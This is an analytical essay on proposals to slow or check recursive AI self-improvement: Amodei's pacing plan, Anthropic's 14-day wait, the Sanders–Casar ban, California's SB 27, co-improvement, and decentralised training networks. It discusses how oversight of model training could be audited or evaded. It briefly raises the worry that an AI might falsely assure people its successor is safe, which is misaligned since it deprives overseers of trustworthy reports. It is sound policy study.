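All these rules depend on distinguishing ordinary AI development, which already relies heavily on AI, from the kind that calls for a stop. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, has started an initiative on this problem. Its first part, Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, addresses how to tell the two apart and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

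A rule that applied to any use of AI would cover nearly everything Anthropic does, since Claude writes more than 80% of the company's code. If the rule applied only to full autonomy, a company could easily avoid it by having someone approve each change without understanding it.

Looking at the configuration seems more promising, because the same model can be harmless in one configuration and risky in another. An autoresearch agent runs in a closed loop, but the small model it trains never becomes the next agent. At Anthropic, new models help build their successors, but people still make many of the decisions. A workable definition would probably require both that the loop has no human checkpoint and that the model it produces does the next round of research.

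### Amodei's plan

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarises its five parts:

- Companies assess the risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, as well as before its release.
- Government agencies, or testers that they license, test the models and can block both releases and training runs.
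- Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
- Companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
- An agency blocks models that pass set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

The waiting period has attracted the most attention, but it ends after a fixed time whether or not anyone has examined the model, so it isn't a human checkpoint. The power to block a training run is closer to one. Parekh compares it to a licence to train, and an agency could refuse to let a company build a model even without an immediate danger.

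Amodei still opposes a general pause. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security work can go ahead. It has also delayed the first phase of training its next model from November to January or later. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days partly to investors, who want new models quickly. Anthropic had listed its shares earlier that month.

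In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei acknowledged that when Anthropic calls for regulation, critics accuse it of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that suit the company.

The charge has some basis in an earlier draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in the autumn. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that the draft would have overridden so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than no bill. The November plan is less open to this objection, because Amodei now wants federal law mainly to set a minimum and leave states free to go further. The plan also exempts small companies, though newcomers would face the rules as soon as they caught up.

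### How much time a wait would buy

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that it would take six more generations of Claude to get from the start of recursive self-improvement to dangerous capability, so the waits would total 84 days. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. He wants the car to stop, and now thinks 85 would have described Amodei's proposal more accurately.

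The real delay could be even shorter, because research continues with the previous model during the wait. Suppose the new model would make research 20% faster. In 60 days, the old model would do the work that the new one could do in 50, so the wait delays research by only 10 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the same wait delays it by 30 days. The wait therefore slows research more when each generation is a large improvement over the last, which is when people would most need the delay.

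Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the waiting-period rule in the AI Futures Project's model of how fast AI might take off. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei has written could greatly reduce the risk if pacing provided it. The exact numbers depend on a model whose predictions for 2026 were badly off, but the reason the delays are short does not depend on that model.

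For the same reason, a wait would set the company back by less than its full length. Parekh reports Amodei's observation that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Although 90 days could be most of such a lead, a company that went without a 20% gain in research speed for that long would lose only 15 days of research, and it could still sell access to the new model in the meantime.

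### The employees' letter

A company that slows down alone may still fall behind, which may worry hundreds of its staff as much as its investors. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among others. Willison later reported 1,324 signatories, including Pachocki, Amodei and Clark.

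They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argue that companies and countries may need more time, but that each is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likewise reported that no company felt able to slow down alone.

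The letter specifies no trigger for a slowdown and sets no limit. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz stresses that it asks people to prepare ways to coordinate and does not call for a change of pace now. Fortune (2026) called the language careful and slightly vague. That probably helped attract signatures, since people who disagree about when to slow down can still agree that somebody should develop a way to do it.

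### Two bills

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much stricter proposal, a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). According to the official summary (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*), a cabinet-level agency would monitor frontier systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and, if necessary, the destruction of a superintelligence. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison.

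The definition of superintelligence is the weak point. The summary defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Today's models already match people at many tasks, so a prosecutor could argue that the first part of the definition covers them.

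A ban on recursive self-improvement alone would avoid this problem, but it would need the definition Jackson is looking for. Political support is another problem. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how many members of Congress would back the bill.

SB 27, a Californian bill that Senator Josh Becker introduced in December 2026, uses numbers where the federal bill uses descriptions. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. From April 2027 these companies could use only a fixed share of their compute for research and development. They would also have to wait before using a new model in that research. The bill leaves the share and the length of the wait blank for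 now.

Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they list several loopholes. The most serious is that both rules apply only to models above 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could train a new, smaller model with the latest methods and use it immediately. They think such a model could already outperform the older, larger models that have completed the waiting period.

That seems doubtful at the rates economists have estimated. Grok 4 used about 50 times the limit, and if better methods tripled the value of compute every year, making up that difference would take about 3.6 years (log 50 / log 3). The loophole matters sooner if methods now improve much faster, or if companies train small models on the output of large ones.

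### Who would check

The proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Trigger | Who must approve | What stops | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing red line | An AI able to copy or improve itself | A person | Unapproved self-improvement | Left to international coordination |
| Anthropic's policy | AI doubles the pace of progress | Nobody outside the company | Nothing automatically | The company, with some outside review |
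| Anthropic's 14-day wait | A model that advances the frontier | Nobody | Its use in capability research | The company |
| Amodei's plan | A much more capable model, or a capability threshold | An agency, for training and release | Research use for 60 to 90 days, and any run the agency blocks | The agency, licensed testers and evaluators inside the company |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence or advanced development | A new agency | Advanced development, until rules exist | The new agency |
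| SB 27 | Size of the model and research budget | Nobody | Research use of new models, and research beyond a share of compute | Independent auditors, from October 2028 |

Checking that a company is waiting is harder than checking a release, because everything happens inside the company. An inspector would have to know which model an agent was running on and what the work was for. Some work has two purposes. For example, a method for supervising strong models, like the one in Anthropic's alignment experiment, makes a model both more accurate and easier to control.

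The compute limit in SB 27 has the same problem. An auditor would need to know how a company divides its compute, and Anthropic cancelled the part of METR's assessment that covered this. Lifland and colleagues also warn that each developer could count operations in its own way, and that the first independent checks would come 18 months after the limit took effect. If AI automates research in 2027, as they expect, nobody outside the companies would have checked the figures by then.

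OpenAI's leaders published their own plan on the same day as Amodei. They proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would raise these limits only as safeguards proved effective. Parekh points out that the plan includes no role for government and no way to enforce the limits.

### Co-improvement

Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster of Meta would rather keep people in the research itself than put a barrier between one model and the next, as the proposals above do. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), they define "co-improvement" as research that people and AI do together, from choosing the problem to analysing the errors, so that both get better at it. They argue that developers should measure how well a model works with researchers and train it to do so, as they have trained models to write code. Foerster had earlier helped to write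 *The AI Scientist*, a paper on fully automated research.

They claim that this route is both faster and safer. People and AI are good at different things, so together they should find new methods sooner than either would alone. Past advances, such as the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures and the AlexNet model that learned from it, took people years of work and many dead ends, and a capable AI partner could shorten such work. They also argue that people who take part in every step can see more of what is going on and have more chances to steer. An autonomous system might instead pursue a version of "solving AI" that leaves out human needs.

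Weston and Foerster's argument that co-improvement would be faster than self-improvement is incomplete, because they offer no experiment. The history they cite shows that AI could help people who would otherwise work alone, but it doesn't compare co-improvement with AI working alone. The nearest evidence, from Anthropic's alignment experiment, is mixed. Vague starting directions from people helped the agents, but detailed workflows held them back.

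Any advantage in speed may also be temporary. By Amdahl's law, the share of the work that people keep limits how much AI can speed up the whole. Weston and Foerster expect AI to overtake people at more and more tasks, and think successful co-improvement will end in a superintelligence able to improve itself. Once an autonomous loop is faster, competition will push companies to drop the human partner.

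The safety argument for co-improvement is stronger. Conitzer worries that people will defer to an AI that assures them its successor is safe. Someone who helped design the successor would be harder to fool than someone who sees only the finished model and a favourable report. This still depends on people being able to follow the reasoning. Co-improvement also gives a regulator nothing to enforce, because it has no trigger and no point at which the work must stop.

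### Rules for a network with no operator

Almost all of these rules assume that there is a company to give orders to. A decentralised network would fall far outside SB 27, for example. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and renting its servers would have cost under $2 million. At the same price, even a run that reached the threshold would cost around $40 million, far below $1 billion, and dozens of contributors would split the cost. Amodei's plan also leaves out networks, because it covers only companies at or near the frontier. The Beijing red line has no such minimum, but it doesn't specify who would enforce it.

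A law aimed at networks could apply to several groups. Contributors are the most obvious group, but the law would be hardest to enforce against them because network IDs like those in Covenant-72B can change hands and contributors may live in many countries. If one contributor quits, the network continues with the rest.

Chip owners are easier to find when contributors need powerful hardware. Each peer in Covenant-72B needed about eight B200 GPUs, and a government could require companies that rent out such servers to ask customers what they use them for. But twenty customers with eight chips each would look like ordinary small businesses. Agora's contributors mostly used consumer GPUs, which people can keep at home.

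Protocol developers have more control than the word "decentralised" suggests. Covenant-72B, for example, depended on a small team, one validator and Cloudflare's storage. A court order to the team, the validator or Cloudflare could slow or stop a run, at least until contributors set up a replacement.

American courts have ruled on software without an ordinary owner. Ooki DAO was a trading service that its token holders governed by vote. In 2023 a federal court found that regulators could sue it as an association. Nobody appeared to defend it. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), an appeals court held that the Treasury could not sanction the unchangeable parts of Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the origin of cryptocurrency, because nobody could own them. Neither case involved AI, but they suggest that people who vote on a training protocol could be liable for it, and that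 regulators may be unable to sanction code that nobody can alter.

Developers could also build the delay into the protocol. Teutonic's software now replaces the best model automatically, but it could instead hold each winning model for 14 days or until several named reviewers approved it. This would give a network something like a human checkpoint without a central operator. Contributors who disliked the delay could copy the code and remove it, so the rule would last only as long as most of them, or the people paying them, preferred to keep it.

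Sites that host finished models can delete them, and GitHub could close Hyperspace's archive. That would make the results harder to find, but people would still have the copies they had already downloaded.

The companies whose models run the agents may have the most influence. Autoresearch agents usually run on Claude or Codex, and a company can cut off customers who use its models in a closed loop. But SB 27 would let a developer serve a new model to customers during the waiting period, and Lifland and colleagues note that start-ups could use that model for AI research immediately. A network of agents could also use a new frontier model to improve other models while the developer's own researchers were still waiting.
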